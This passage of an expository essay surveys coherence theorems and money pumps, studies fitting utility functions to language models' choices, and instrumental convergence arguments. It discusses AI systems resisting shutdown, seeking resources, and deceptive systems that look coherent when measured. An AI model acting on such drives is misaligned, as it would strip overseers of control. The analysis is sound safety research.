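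Doubling both sides of the second inequality gives the opposite of the first, so no utility function fits.

To turn this into a loss, Yudkowsky imagines a switch with two settings, a certain $1 million and a 90% chance of $5 million. It starts on the certain $1 million. He will flip a coin. On heads you get nothing, and on tails you get whatever the switch is set to. Before the flip, you are comparing a 50% chance of $1 million with a 45% chance of $5 million, so you pay a penny to move the switch. After the coin lands tails, you are comparing a certain $1 million with a 90% chance of $5 million, so you pay another penny to move it back.

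He admits in a footnote that none of these demonstrations is a proper theorem. He offers them to give a sense of the many real theorems, which he says all point to the same mathematical structure.

A strategy is *dominated* if another available strategy is better in some way the agent cares about and worse in none. According to the coherence theorems, an agent is liable to follow a dominated strategy unless some utility function represents it. The argument is that a sufficiently advanced AI won't follow dominated strategies, so a utility function will represent it. People often add that such an AI will probably gather resources and resist being switched off.

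### Thornley's objection

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley examined the theorems that people cite and found that none of them shows that an agent must maximize expected utility to avoid dominated strategies.

The von Neumann–Morgenstern, Savage and Bolker–Jeffrey theorems have no bearing on dominated strategies. Cox's theorem concerns degrees of belief. Dutch book arguments show only that someone whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability will accept a set of bets that is bound to lose. They don't constrain what that person wants. Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, which Yudkowsky had named as the real argument for expected utility, does connect avoiding dominated strategies with maximizing expected utility, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

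This undermines the image of the spotlights. Every theorem that ends in a utility function assumes completeness, so their agreement is no evidence for completeness, and their convergence on one conclusion is not the successful robustness analysis it resembles. Thornley thinks Omohundro overlooked completeness altogether.

Thornley argues that an agent can lack a preference between $X$ and $Y$ in two ways, and that slightly improving one option can tell them apart. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten one-dollar bills will choose whichever pot gets an eleventh. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album may also have no preference, but adding a dollar to the egg probably won't make her prefer it, because she has a preferential gap rather than indifference. Completeness rules out such gaps, so it needs a defence. An agent offered $X$ or $Y$ has to do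 something, but if it reliably picks neither, it could have a preferential gap instead of being indifferent.

A utility function can't represent a gap in an agent's preferences as a tie. *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) gives a short proof using pizza toppings. Suppose an agent prefers pepperoni to mushroom and has no preference between anchovy and either of them. If having no preference meant having equal utility, anchovy would have the same utility as both mushroom and pepperoni. Mushroom and pepperoni would then have equal utility, which contradicts the agent's preference for pepperoni.

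There is a money pump for gaps too. Suppose the woman prefers the egg (A) to the egg minus a dollar (A-minus), but has no preference between the album (B) and either of them. She has the egg. Someone offers to swap it for the album, and she may as well accept. Then he offers to swap the album for A-minus, and again she may as well accept. After both trades she has the egg back but has lost a dollar.

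Unlike the dean's scheme, this one doesn't force her to go along, because her preferences allow her to refuse at both steps. So Thornley suggests a policy of never choosing anything you like less than an option you have already turned down. Having given up the egg, she will not accept the egg minus a dollar. She keeps the album and has lost nothing by her own standards.

The policy never makes her act against her preferences, provided that they are transitive and she can foresee her options and predict her own choices. Suppose it did. Then she has turned down A and now has two options, one that the policy forbids because it is worse than A and another that she likes even less. Since her preferences are transitive, both are worse than A. But she would have foreseen this and taken A in the first place.

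A commenter found a flaw in the policy's original wording. Suppose you turn down $100 for a lottery ticket that is very likely to win $1,000, and the ticket loses. Somebody then offers you $99. Under that wording, you can't take it, because it is less than the $100 you turned down. Thornley agreed, and limited the policy to cases where no uncertainty has been resolved since you turned down the earlier option.

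### What the critics said

Several readers disliked the title because the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is a theorem about coherence. One of them compared the post to announcing that there are no voting impossibility theorems because the assumptions of Arrow's theorem don't always hold. Thornley answered that people may call the theorems what they like, as long as they stop using them to support a claim about dominated strategies. He is right about that, though he probably lost some readers because of the title.

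Yudkowsky replied that he could easily supply the missing part. Whenever the agent has no preference between two goods, he would swap them in whichever direction helped to complete a money pump, and the agent would have no reason to object. But an agent that follows Thornley's policy would object to exactly the swap that would leave it worse off. Yudkowsky also asked for a concrete example of something powerful that is incoherent and not dominated, and suggested that Thornley was in effect pointing at a rock, which nobody can exploit because it wants nothing. Thornley said that a rock is the wrong example because one can describe it as indifferent between all options, which would make its preferences complete.

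A better criticism is that the policy requires a lot of foresight. One commenter considered an agent that prefers A to B and B to C, but has a gap between A and C. Offered A or C, it might take C, then pay a penny to trade up to B and another to trade up to A. Thornley pointed out that the agent would have taken A at once if it had foreseen these trades. But he conceded that he had become less sure it is reasonable to assume an AI knows in advance what trades it will be offered, and that without this assumption there may be some reason to expect transitive preferences. Complete preferences don't protect against surprises either, since any agent that passes up A because it wrongly expects a better offer will regret it.

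The agent also has to remember what it has turned down. Another commenter argued that an agent that ranks everything might be simpler, and that anyone searching for the most powerful agent will probably end up with something close to an expected utility maximizer. This may be true, but it is a guess about what training tends to produce, and money pump arguments don't establish it.

### A pump that forces the agent to pay

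Gustafsson was aware that the pump for gaps forces nobody to do anything, and he built one that does. Apply it to the woman with the egg. She gets up to four offers, one after another, and accepting any of the first three ends the series:

1. the egg minus one dollar
2. the egg minus two dollars
3. the album
4. the album minus one dollar, or else she keeps the egg.

We can work backward from the fourth offer, where she has no preference and might do either. At the third, she can take the album, or go on and perhaps end up with the album minus a dollar. Going on can't lead to anything she likes better than the album, so the cautious choice is to take the album. The second offer is therefore a choice between the egg minus two dollars and the album, and again she might do either. So at the first offer she can lose one dollar, or go on and risk losing two, with no prospect of anything she prefers.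 She pays the dollar, even though she could have kept the egg for free.

The argument depends on a principle that Gustafsson calls decision-tree separability, which says that whether a choice is rational depends only on the options the agent can still reach, not on those she turned down earlier. Thornley's policy violates this principle. A woman who follows the policy knows that if she turns down the album, she won't later accept the album minus a dollar. She can therefore safely turn down the third offer, and so she can refuse every offer and keep the egg.

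Philosophers can reasonably disagree about whether it is irrational to let past options affect a present choice. Gustafsson is asking what rationality requires of a person, but someone forecasting an AI's behavior needs to know whether the AI will in fact ignore the options it has turned down. There is no obvious reason to expect that it will, since a program can keep a list of them.

The same kind of commitment helps the person with Yudkowsky's switch. If she decides before the coin flip that she wants the 90% chance and then leaves the switch alone, she pays one penny for something she wanted and is not exploited. *On The Independence Axiom* (2026) argues that dropping independence does not make an agent irrational or exploitable.

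Thornley points out that Gustafsson's money pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume that the agent's preferences are complete, so if completeness fails, much of the rest of Gustafsson's case fails too. For continuity, Gustafsson claims only "almost a money-pump argument".

### Could an agent with gaps end up acting like a maximizer?

Avoiding losses isn't quite enough, because an agent can also miss a gain. Suppose the woman can swap her egg for the album, and then the album for the egg plus a dollar. If she accepts only trades that she strictly prefers, a rule Wentworth once suggested, she refuses the first swap and misses a free dollar. A policy about options she has already turned down doesn't obviously help, since she hasn't turned anything down when she is offered the first swap.

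Petersen deals with both problems in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). His agent compares whole plans. At each point, it picks any acceptable plan that was not worse than another acceptable plan at an earlier stage. In the example, keeping the egg is worse than ending up with the egg plus a dollar, so the agent won't keep the egg, but it may end up with the album or with the egg and the dollar. Petersen proves that such agents neither accept sure losses nor pass up sure gains, even under uncertainty. His proofs are a direct answer to Wentworth and Lorell's earlier argument that incomplete preferences lead to dominated strategies.

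He doesn't need transitivity and instead uses a weaker condition from the philosopher Richard Bradley, who argues in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015) that rational preferences need not be complete. The condition forbids any chain of preferences that returns to its starting point and contains at least one strict preference. The professor's preferences violate this condition, but the egg owner's do not.

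Thornley had conceded another worry to a commenter, that each time the agent turns down an option it loses some freedom in later choices, and after enough varied decisions it must act as if its preferences were complete. Petersen shows that if no new options appear, the agent's choice between its original acceptable options stays arbitrary. If unexpected options do appear, its past choices can constrain it, but only up to a limit. If the options fall into classes, where the agent can compare any two options in the same class but none from different classes, then the number of options it can still pick between arbitrarily never falls below the number of classes.

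He also argues that an agent doesn't acquire a preference by following through on an arbitrary choice. If a hungry, thirsty mule standing between hay and water starts walking towards the hay, anyone can predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have gone to the water.

A commenter replied that this redefines the problem. The agent picks a plan at the start and from then on behaves as if it had complete preferences that favour that plan. People who want an AI that doesn't resist being switched off care about what it does, so they gain little from knowing that another plan was also permissible.

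Yudkowsky's hospital example suggests that both are partly right. Suppose Robert has no exchange rate between the lives of children and of old people, so he finds many budgets acceptable and chooses one. If that budget wastes nothing, an accountant can later work out a consistent rate that fits it. But she couldn't have predicted the rate beforehand, and she would have found a different one if he had chosen a different acceptable budget. A utility function can therefore summarize his choice, but it is a poor guide to what else he might have chosen.

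### Everything maximizes something

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised a separate objection, which would apply even if all four axioms were beyond doubt. Nothing in the theorem limits what the outcomes are. They could be entire histories of the world, including everything the agent does. Take any policy at all, such as that of a robot that just twitches, and define

$$u(h) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if every action in history } h \text{ is what the policy prescribes} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

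The twitching robot maximizes this function perfectly. So we can't predict anything about an AI's behaviour just from knowing that it will maximize some utility function.

Katja Grace (2021), of the research group AI Impacts, illustrates the point with a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The airline could claim to have money-pumped the traveller, but she isn't worried, because she wanted to visit Paris and come back.

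Money-pump arguments work only once we specify what the agent cares about. The dean exploits the candidate if the candidate wants to get a good contract and keep her money, but not if she enjoys bribing deans. Gustafsson handles this by treating two outcomes as different only if it can be rational to care about the difference. That rule may be fair for judging people, but it doesn't help much with predicting what an AI will do, because training might leave the AI caring about differences that philosophers would consider irrational to care about.

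Grace accepts that coherence is compatible with any behaviour, but still thinks that coherence arguments imply a force towards goal-directed behaviour. According to AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, this force applies only to creatures whose choices can thwart their own preferences. For example, a cleaning robot might want clean floors, rather weakly, and sometimes track mud over what it has just washed. If it can notice this and change, it will probably get better at keeping floors clean, and will look more like something with a goal. The twitching robot has nothing to correct. So Grace's argument is about how something that already has ordinary goals will change, and it can't show that a trained system has such goals to begin with.

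Developers have good reason to fix an AI agent that books the same flight twice, but much less reason to remove an inconsistency that would cause a loss only if an adversary made four offers in a particular order. Gustafsson says explicitly that his argument doesn't depend on whether anyone is likely to face a money pump, since he thinks that whether a person is rational can't depend on luck. But that likelihood matters a great deal for predicting an AI's behavior. Removing inconsistencies also takes computation, and Yudkowsky grants that perfect coherence usually takes too much. He adds that a powerful AI might still look coherent to us because its remaining lapses might be too subtle for humans to notice.

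### What survives without completeness?

The argument against cyclic preferences still holds. The professor's cyclic preferences leave her worse off whether or not she can compare everything else in her life, and a capable AI with ordinary goals has reason to get rid of preferences like them.

If the agent's preferences still satisfy the other axioms, a *set* of utility functions can represent them in place of a single one. The agent then prefers one option to another only when every function in the set ranks it higher. (Thornley pointed a commenter to a theorem of roughly this form.) For the delivery robot with the gap, the set contains every function that gives on-time delivery a utility between 6 and 8. We can still predict that the robot will take a gamble with an 85% chance of early delivery and refuse one with a 55% chance, but we can't predict its choice at 70%.

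Some predictions about advanced AI are more robust to this change than others. An agent that wants eggs and albums, and has no rate of exchange between them, still wants more money, because money buys both. So the argument that capable agents will tend to gather resources requires only that resources be useful by all of the agent's standards. The argument that they will resist being switched off requires more, because an agent with a gap in its preferences between being switched off and staying on won't necessarily give up anything to affect which happens. For this reason, some researchers want to build such gaps into agents.

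How much this matters depends on how extensive the gaps are. One of Thornley's commenters observed that giving a perfect maximizer a single gap about something trivial would mean, by the theorem, that no utility function represents it any longer, yet it would be just as dangerous as before. Thornley replied that an agent can have any number of gaps without following dominated strategies, and that an agent with many gaps may behave very differently from a maximizer. Money pump arguments can't show which kind of agent a particular AI will be, so somebody has to look at its choices.

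## Do today's language models behave as if they had utility functions?

Engineers don't write a utility function into a language model, but researchers can make a model choose between outcomes thousands of times and check whether a single set of numbers accounts for its answers. Three claims about such a utility function are easy to confuse. It may *fit* the choices the model has already made, it may *predict* choices the model hasn't yet been offered, or it may *move* the model to work towards outcomes with high numbers even when nobody is asking it to choose. For example, a score that puts dark chocolate above milk chocolate may fit all the chocolate a man has bought this year. It also predicts his choices if he takes the dark kind in a shop he has never visited, and it moves him if he will walk across town to get it.

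Forecasting what an AI will do when left to itself requires a utility function that influences its behaviour, but most of the evidence is about how well a utility function fits a model's choices. In these studies, a model "prefers" whatever it picks more often, and the word implies nothing about feelings or intentions.

### Fitting numbers to forced choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) had 23 language models choose between two outcomes at a time, drawn from a list of 500. The outcomes included "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and the model answered "A" or "B". Because the order of the options can affect the answer, the researchers asked each question several times in each order and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

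They then fitted a formula that goes back to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. In a Thurstonian model, an outcome's utility varies from one comparison to the next, following a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The probability of choosing $x$ over $y$ is

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi(z), \qquad z = \frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}$$

The number $z$ is the gap between the two means relative to how much the utilities vary. The cumulative normal distribution $\Phi$ converts $z$ into a probability, which is one half when the means are equal.

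Suppose three outcomes have means of 2, 1 and 0, and each has a variance of 1. The formula then predicts that the model will pick the best over the middle one 76% of the time, the middle one over the worst 76% of the time, and the best over the worst 92% of the time. If the first two rates stayed at 76% but the model picked the best over the worst only 60% of the time, no choice of means and variances would fit all three rates, so the formula can fail to describe a model's choices.

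The largest models' preferences rarely formed cycles. Fewer than 1% of the sampled triples did, whereas coin flips would produce a cycle in 25%. The formula fitted larger models better than smaller ones. The researchers also offered gambles, such as a 50% chance of $100. In larger models, the utility of a gamble was closer to the average utility of its possible results, which it should equal under expected utility theory.

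Some of the fitted numbers are disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that one life in Japan was worth roughly ten in the United States, although its answers to direct questions may contradict that preference.

The design requires a model to answer "A" or "B", so its answers can't reveal a preferential gap. And a model that always picks the first option will look indifferent once the researchers swap the order and combine the results.

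A good fit is also weaker evidence of values than it seems. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) had seven open models compare 50 jokes by how funny they were and 50 people by which one a runaway car should hit. The models also compared 50 American cities by population and 50 isotopes by half-life. If a model knows the cities' populations, a score for each city will fit its answers very well, but that fit isn't evidence that the model values larger populations.

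Chawla and colleagues also found cycles. When GPT-OSS 20B had to choose whom the car should kill, it picked the male athlete over the male executive, the executive over the old woman and, by a wide margin, the old woman over the athlete. No Thurstonian model can reproduce this cycle, however large its variances, because the outcome with the higher mean is always more likely to be chosen.

Their general test was stricter than a search for cycles. It assumes that random errors have the same spread for every item, so the best of three items must beat the worst at least as often as it beats the middle one. Nearly every combination of model and task broke this kind of rule by more than chance would allow, even when the wording and order stayed fixed. The formula that Mazeika and colleagues used lets the spread differ between outcomes, so its predictions can break the rule too. But under that formula,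 the best item must still beat the worst at least as often as it beats the middle one, or at least as often as the middle one beats the worst.

Chawla and colleagues suspect that the inconsistent answers come from several rankings, each of them consistent. In an election where three voters rank the candidates A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, even though each voter is consistent. A model that learned from millions of writers might likewise answer according to one ranking on one occasion and another on the next.

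To test this, they hid a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted them from the rest. In most cases, a mixture of up to five rankings predicted the hidden pairs at least as well as a single ranking, and helped most with half-lives and the car dilemmas. In the car dilemmas, one ranking was enough for Gemma 4 31B, while DeepSeek-R1 14B needed nearly five.

However, DeepSeek-R1 14B also had several rankings of cities by population, with Denver third in two of them and 41st in the main one. Population is a matter of fact, so some of what looks like a conflict between values in these models may be ordinary confusion.

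### What averaging does to choices

Combining consistent rankings can create a cycle, and combining cycles can create a consistent ranking. Imagine that a model answers the same three questions with the options in two different orders:

| How often the model picks | First order | Second order | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| B over C | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| A over C | 40% | 90% | 65% |

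In the first order, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. In the second order, the cycle is reversed. The averages give a consistent ranking of A above B above C, but the model didn't follow that ranking in either order.

Wasson, Song and colleagues found something like this in practice in *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026). They showed five models pairs of one-sentence descriptions of wrongdoing and asked which was morally worse. Each description broke one of seven principles, such as loyalty, fairness or care for people's physical well-being. They tested all 21 pairs of principles at six levels of severity and in both orders, giving 12 sets of choices per model and 60 in total. They read the probability of each answer directly from the model instead of asking repeatedly and counting the answers.

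A set fits a single ranking weakly if the model gives the higher-ranked principle at least half the probability in every pair, and firmly if it gives at least 90%. Of the 60 sets, 36 fit weakly and only eight fit firmly, six of them from GPT-5.2. The researchers also tested whether each set could be a mixture of several rankings, and 13 could. This gives little support to Chawla and colleagues' explanation, although a mixture can fail an exact test and still predict better than a single ranking.

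If a model answered by flipping a coin, its 21 answers would form a ranking in only about one set in 400, so 36 out of 60 is clear evidence of some order in these choices.

The effect of presentation order is harder to excuse. In 26 of Wasson and colleagues' 30 combinations of model and severity, swapping the two descriptions changed the ranking or changed which principles formed cycles. In one of Grok's sets, physical harm went from the worst violation to the second least bad. Yet when the researchers averaged each model's answers over all 12 sets, four of the five models had a consistent ranking, with physical harm the worst violation and disloyalty the least bad. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the average ranking did not match the ranking from any single set.

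Mazeika and colleagues also averaged over the order of the options, so the low rate of cycles they found applies to averaged preferences. Averaging is reasonable if order only obscures a stable preference, and it gives a fair prediction of what a model will do over many conversations. But a user sees the options in one order and gets one answer, which the average may predict badly. Wasson and colleagues ran their models with reasoning switched off, so models that reason before answering may be more consistent.

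### Does the fit extend to new choices?

Utility functions fitted to some of a model's choices predict its other choices of the same kind very well. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted Thurstonian utilities to the choices of seven models in four areas: saving people of various religions, saving animals of various species, saving people from various countries, and adopting various policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and 88.9% in the worst of the 28 combinations of model and area. Some of these predictions were probably easy, since one option might save many more lives than the other, but the average was still 92.1% for policies, which involve no such numbers.

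These new pairs used the same outcomes in the same kind of question. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) changed the outcomes. They reasoned that if a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved A to B. Their approach resembles Thornley's test for a preferential gap.

They took 100 outcomes from the list that Mazeika and colleagues used and turned each into a seven-step ladder, with three worse versions below the original and three better versions above it. For example, a ladder about free speech might start with a law that lets people criticize officials in private and end with one that protects criticism everywhere. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the steps, people revised some of them, and the researchers dropped any ladder whose steps GPT-5.5 did not put in the intended order.

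Each model then compared every step of every ladder with 30 unrelated outcomes, 20 times each. For one ladder and one unrelated outcome, this produces seven win rates, which should never fall as the ladder rises:

$$p_1 \leq p_2 \leq \dots \leq p_7$$

Each model produced 3,000 of these curves. For GPT-5.4, 41.3% of the curves never fell, compared with 58.6% when reasoning was on. The table shows this percentage for five of the models tested.

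| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |

The models could rank the steps correctly. GPT-5.4 with reasoning off picked the higher of two steps on the same ladder 99% of the time. The contradictions appeared only when it compared those steps with something else.

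The test is strict, because a single dip fails the whole curve. If dips were independent, GPT-5.4's 41.3% would mean that about one step in seven went the wrong way. Most curves still rose overall. A simple formula predicted the held-out choices well from the step number and the identity of the unrelated outcome. Given one trial in which the model chose the ladder outcome and one in which it didn't, the formula gave the first a higher probability about 92% of the time, compared with 66% when the researchers shuffled the step numbers. So a utility function that rises along the ladder predicts the choices fairly well, even though they often contradict it.

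Some of the dips may be less damaging than they look. The researchers set the models to give their most probable answer every time, so a model that gave one option a 51% probability would pick it in all ten repeats of a question. A tiny shift in a near tie could then look like a firm reversal. An agent with a preferential gap could also choose either option without contradicting itself.

The test scores models too highly when they barely respond to the ladder, because a flat curve never falls. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score in the study, but its average curve was unusually flat. With reasoning on, a statistical test found a reliable trend in only 58% of its curves, the lowest share of any model.

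Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models were more coherent. Ajayi and colleagues found no such pattern. Within the GPT-5.4 family the middle size did best, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, scored 60%, slightly above GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Reasoning helped every GPT-5.4 model but not GLM-4.5. The two studies measured different things, and companies often train small models on the outputs of larger ones, so these results don't isolate the effect of size. The evidence also doesn't establish how the newest models behave, since Ajayi, Zhou, Chawla and Wasson all tested models released before September 2026.

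Consistency also varies by subject. With reasoning off, 68% of curves about life and species never fell, compared with 38% of those about personal freedom. With reasoning on, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100% on life and species and 47% on religion. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models are least consistent on subjects where the people who wrote their training data disagree. If so, a utility function will be least accurate on the subjects where people most want to predict what a model will do.

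Changing how the questions are asked can also make a utility function fit a model's answers poorly. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, studied models that estimate what another person wants. If a model says that someone would pay $50 for a lamp and $30 for a clock, it should also say that she would pay $20 to swap the clock for the lamp. The researchers concluded that no single utility function can faithfully summarize such estimates.

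### Do preferred outcomes change what a model does?

To go beyond forced choices, Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire at the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time, which is evidence that the utilities apply outside the "A" or "B" format. But naming a painting is still a choice, and the model gives up nothing by making it.

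*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) added a consequence to the choices by having twenty models from ten providers carry out the tasks they chose. The models had similar preferences over questions and occupational tasks. This rules out the worry that models only talk about preferring some tasks, but it doesn't show whether they will do anything else to bring about an outcome they prefer.

Zhou and Ackerman tested that directly. They asked models to write essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical incidents and translations from Chinese. Each task was part of a competition, and they told the model that a sponsor would pay for a particular outcome if its entry won. The outcome came from the top third of that model's own fitted ranking in one version and from the bottom third in the other. Three other language models then judged which piece was better, without seeing what the sponsor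 had promised.

If the fitted utilities influenced behaviour, models should have done better work for the outcomes they preferred. Work done for preferred outcomes won 51.2% of the comparisons that had a winner, which is indistinguishable from chance, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable effect. By contrast, adding a plea to try hard produced the better result in 76.8% of comparisons, and the effect was reliable in 25 of the 28 combinations. Calling a model "world-class" instead of "skilled" produced the better piece 61.2% of the time.

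Those prompts worked, which shows that the models had room to improve and that the judges could detect improvement. Zhou and Ackerman also found that larger differences in utility had no more effect than smaller ones. They let the models reason only on the essay task, where it made no difference. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 people produced no better work than a competition with no stated outcome.

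A model might have ignored the promise because nothing in its training suggested that a sponsor would keep it. An agent that doubts a reward has little reason to work for it, whatever its utilities. But the models did respond to some consequences. When winning would fund a harmful cause, their work beat work done with no stated outcome only 40.5% of the time. Developers had probably trained the models to avoid these causes, so deliberate training may produce aversions that affect a model's work, while the rankings that nobody intended do not.

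Other behaviour may follow preferences more closely. Zhou and Ackerman describe earlier work by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched which donations they recommended and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they did tasks.

GPT-4o's apparent exchange rate between Japanese and American lives is therefore a poor reason to expect the model to work secretly for Japan. But a charity that asks the model how to divide its budget should worry about the exchange rate, because that situation is much like the one in which researchers measured it.

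### Consistent and scattered errors

An agent that maximizes the wrong utility function should fail in a consistent way, because it keeps aiming at the same wrong outcome. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, looked for this consistency in models' mistakes. They gave models the same task at least 30 times and split the error into two parts:

$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}$$

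*Bias* measures how far the model's average result is from the right one, and *variance* measures how much the results differ from one another. Suppose a delivery robot should stop at a gate. If it always stops three metres past the gate, its average squared error is 9, all of it bias. If it stops three metres short half the time and three metres past the other half, the error is still 9, but all of it is variance. If it stops one metre past or three metres past equally often, its average stop is two metres past. The error is then 5, of which 4 is bias and 1 is variance.

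Hägele and colleagues define *error-incoherence* as the share of the error that comes from variance:

$$\text{Error-incoherence} = \frac{\text{Variance}}{\text{Error}}$$

The three robots score 0, 1 and 0.2. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers used a version of the same split that works with probabilities.

"The Hot Mess of AI" tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. Model size had a less clear effect. Larger Qwen3 models had a smaller share of variance on easy questions, but on the hardest questions the share stayed level or rose with size, and that trend was noisy. Averaging several answers to the same question reduced variance, as expected, but an agent that has already deleted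 a file can't average that action with other attempts.

The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the minimum of a function. As these models grew, bias fell faster than variance, so they learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably. Hägele and colleagues took all this as evidence that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

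RobertM argued in the post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that a relative measure can't support that conclusion. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 hardly ever goes wrong, yet it counts as extremely incoherent because almost all of its error is variance. A broken program that gives the same wrong answer to everything counts as perfectly coherent. A commenter added that the best strategy in some games is to randomize, which the measure could treat as variance however well the system plays.

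Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, accepted the point about the broken program but said he would still rather have the model with almost no bias. If it did pursue an unintended goal, he argued, the goal would probably differ from one run to the next. He added that companies work to reduce total error, and that nothing in this work specifically targets how the remaining error divides between bias and variance. Another author conceded that the word "coherence" had caused confusion. The revised blog post by Hägele and colleagues uses the term "error incoherence" and distinguishes the makeup of a model's errors from how often it makes them.

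Commenters also suspected that difficulty explained the main result. Models reason for longer and make more random mistakes on harder questions, so variance would rise with length even if length did no harm. The researchers had anticipated this and compared attempts at the *same* question. Attempts that ran longer than usual for that question had a much larger share of variance, with about the same accuracy. This answers the simplest version of the objection, but it can't exclude a possibility raised by another reader, that a long chain of reasoning may support more of the possible answers than a short one because of the question and not the model.

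The finding about longer reasoning is much better supported than the one about size. Sohl-Dickstein said that two of three kinds of evidence on size showed more capable systems making less coherent errors. One of the two came from the small models trained to imitate a program, and the other from a survey in which people judged how intelligent and how coherent various animals, organizations and AI systems seemed. Only the third, the Qwen3 results, measured ordinary language models, and those results were mixed.

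Critics also said that the measure would miss an AI that hides its goals. Sohl-Dickstein replied that such a system would show up as bias, since it would consistently bring about an outcome its developers did not want. That is true if the system acts on its goal during the test, but one that behaves well whenever it is measured might show only scattered errors. RobertM made a similar point to another commenter, writing that deceptive systems can look incoherent but friendly under measurement. The measure also defines bias as distance from a known right answer, so it is of little use for open-ended work, where a model would have more room to pursue a goal of its own.

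## What has modelling AI as a utility maximizer revealed, and what has it hidden?

Researchers were reasoning about AI systems that maximize a utility function long before they had language models to test. They wanted to know what could go wrong if a very capable system had the wrong goal. Assuming that the system is a utility maximizer makes this question easier, because a utility maximizer takes the action it expects will best achieve its goal, whatever that goal is. The assumption has helped researchers show that dangers are possible and find flaws in designs, but it has been much less useful for forecasting what a trained system will do. Researchers working on AI systems that people can switch off also found a new line of research after they dropped part of the assumption.

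### A chess robot with a reason to survive

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Omohundro imagined a robot whose only goal is to win at chess and whose designers give it no survival instinct. A robot that chooses whatever leads to the most wins will still try to stay on, because it can't win games when it is switched off. It also has reason to acquire more computers, which would help it win more games, and to stop anyone from changing its goal to playing draughts, because it would then win fewer games of chess.

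The same reasoning applies to goals other than chess. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the general claim, known as the instrumental convergence thesis. Many intelligent agents will probably pursue certain intermediate aims, such as survival and resources, because these raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations.

Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that the step from "power would help an AI achieve its goals" to "the AI would seek power" needs further argument. Money would help him achieve many goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Most people want some money, but very few want to rule the world, so an argument that AI will disempower humanity also has to show how far an AI would go in pursuing power.

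A defender can correctly reply that a maximizer does whatever best serves its whole utility function, which covers everything it cares about. But the chess robot example shows only that survival helps with a goal considered on its own. If the robot also cared about obeying its owner, staying on against her wishes might score badly overall. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* raises the related problem that the argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. A second computer might raise the robot's chance of winning from 99% to 99.1%, but it isn't obvious how much an agent would do for that gain.

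The claim can't hold for all goals either. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes an agent from earlier work that gets a negative reward in every state except shutdown, where it gets zero. Its best option is to shut itself down at once, which makes it fairly safe but useless.

The chess robot, like the Hawk-Dove game, is useful as a counterexample. It shows that a machine could resist shutdown even if nobody had built in a fear of death, which had been reasonable to doubt. It doesn't predict what a company's next model will do, since no company is training a model whose only goal is chess.

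### Shuffling the rewards

A claim about most goals requires counting them. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) did this in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* for finite Markov decision processes, which are models with a finite set of states, a reward for each state, and known probabilities for where each action leads. A policy is optimal if no other policy earns more reward.

A small example shows how the counting works. Suppose an agent can either shut down for good or enter a room with two spots, A and B, and stay in whichever it likes. It cares only about its long-run average reward. If shutdown gives 3, A gives 1 and B gives 0, it will shut down. There are six ways to assign these three rewards to the three states. Shutdown gets the 3 in two of them, and A or B gets it in the other four, so the agent would enter the room under most of these reward functions.

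The theorems generalize this. If one action leads to a region that contains a copy of every option in another region, then for any reward function, at least as many of its shuffles favour the larger region as favour the smaller one. The conditions differ between theorems, and some theorems hold only for very patient agents. Shutdown is a single state that the agent can never leave, so the shuffles usually favour avoiding it. The researchers give the example of Pac-Man, where walking into a ghost leads to one "game over" screen and staying alive leads to thousands of other possibilities. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though most of them look nothing like the game's real score.

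Turner and colleagues also define the power of a state $s$ as the agent's average ability to collect reward from there:

$$\text{POWER}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s) - R(s)\big]$$

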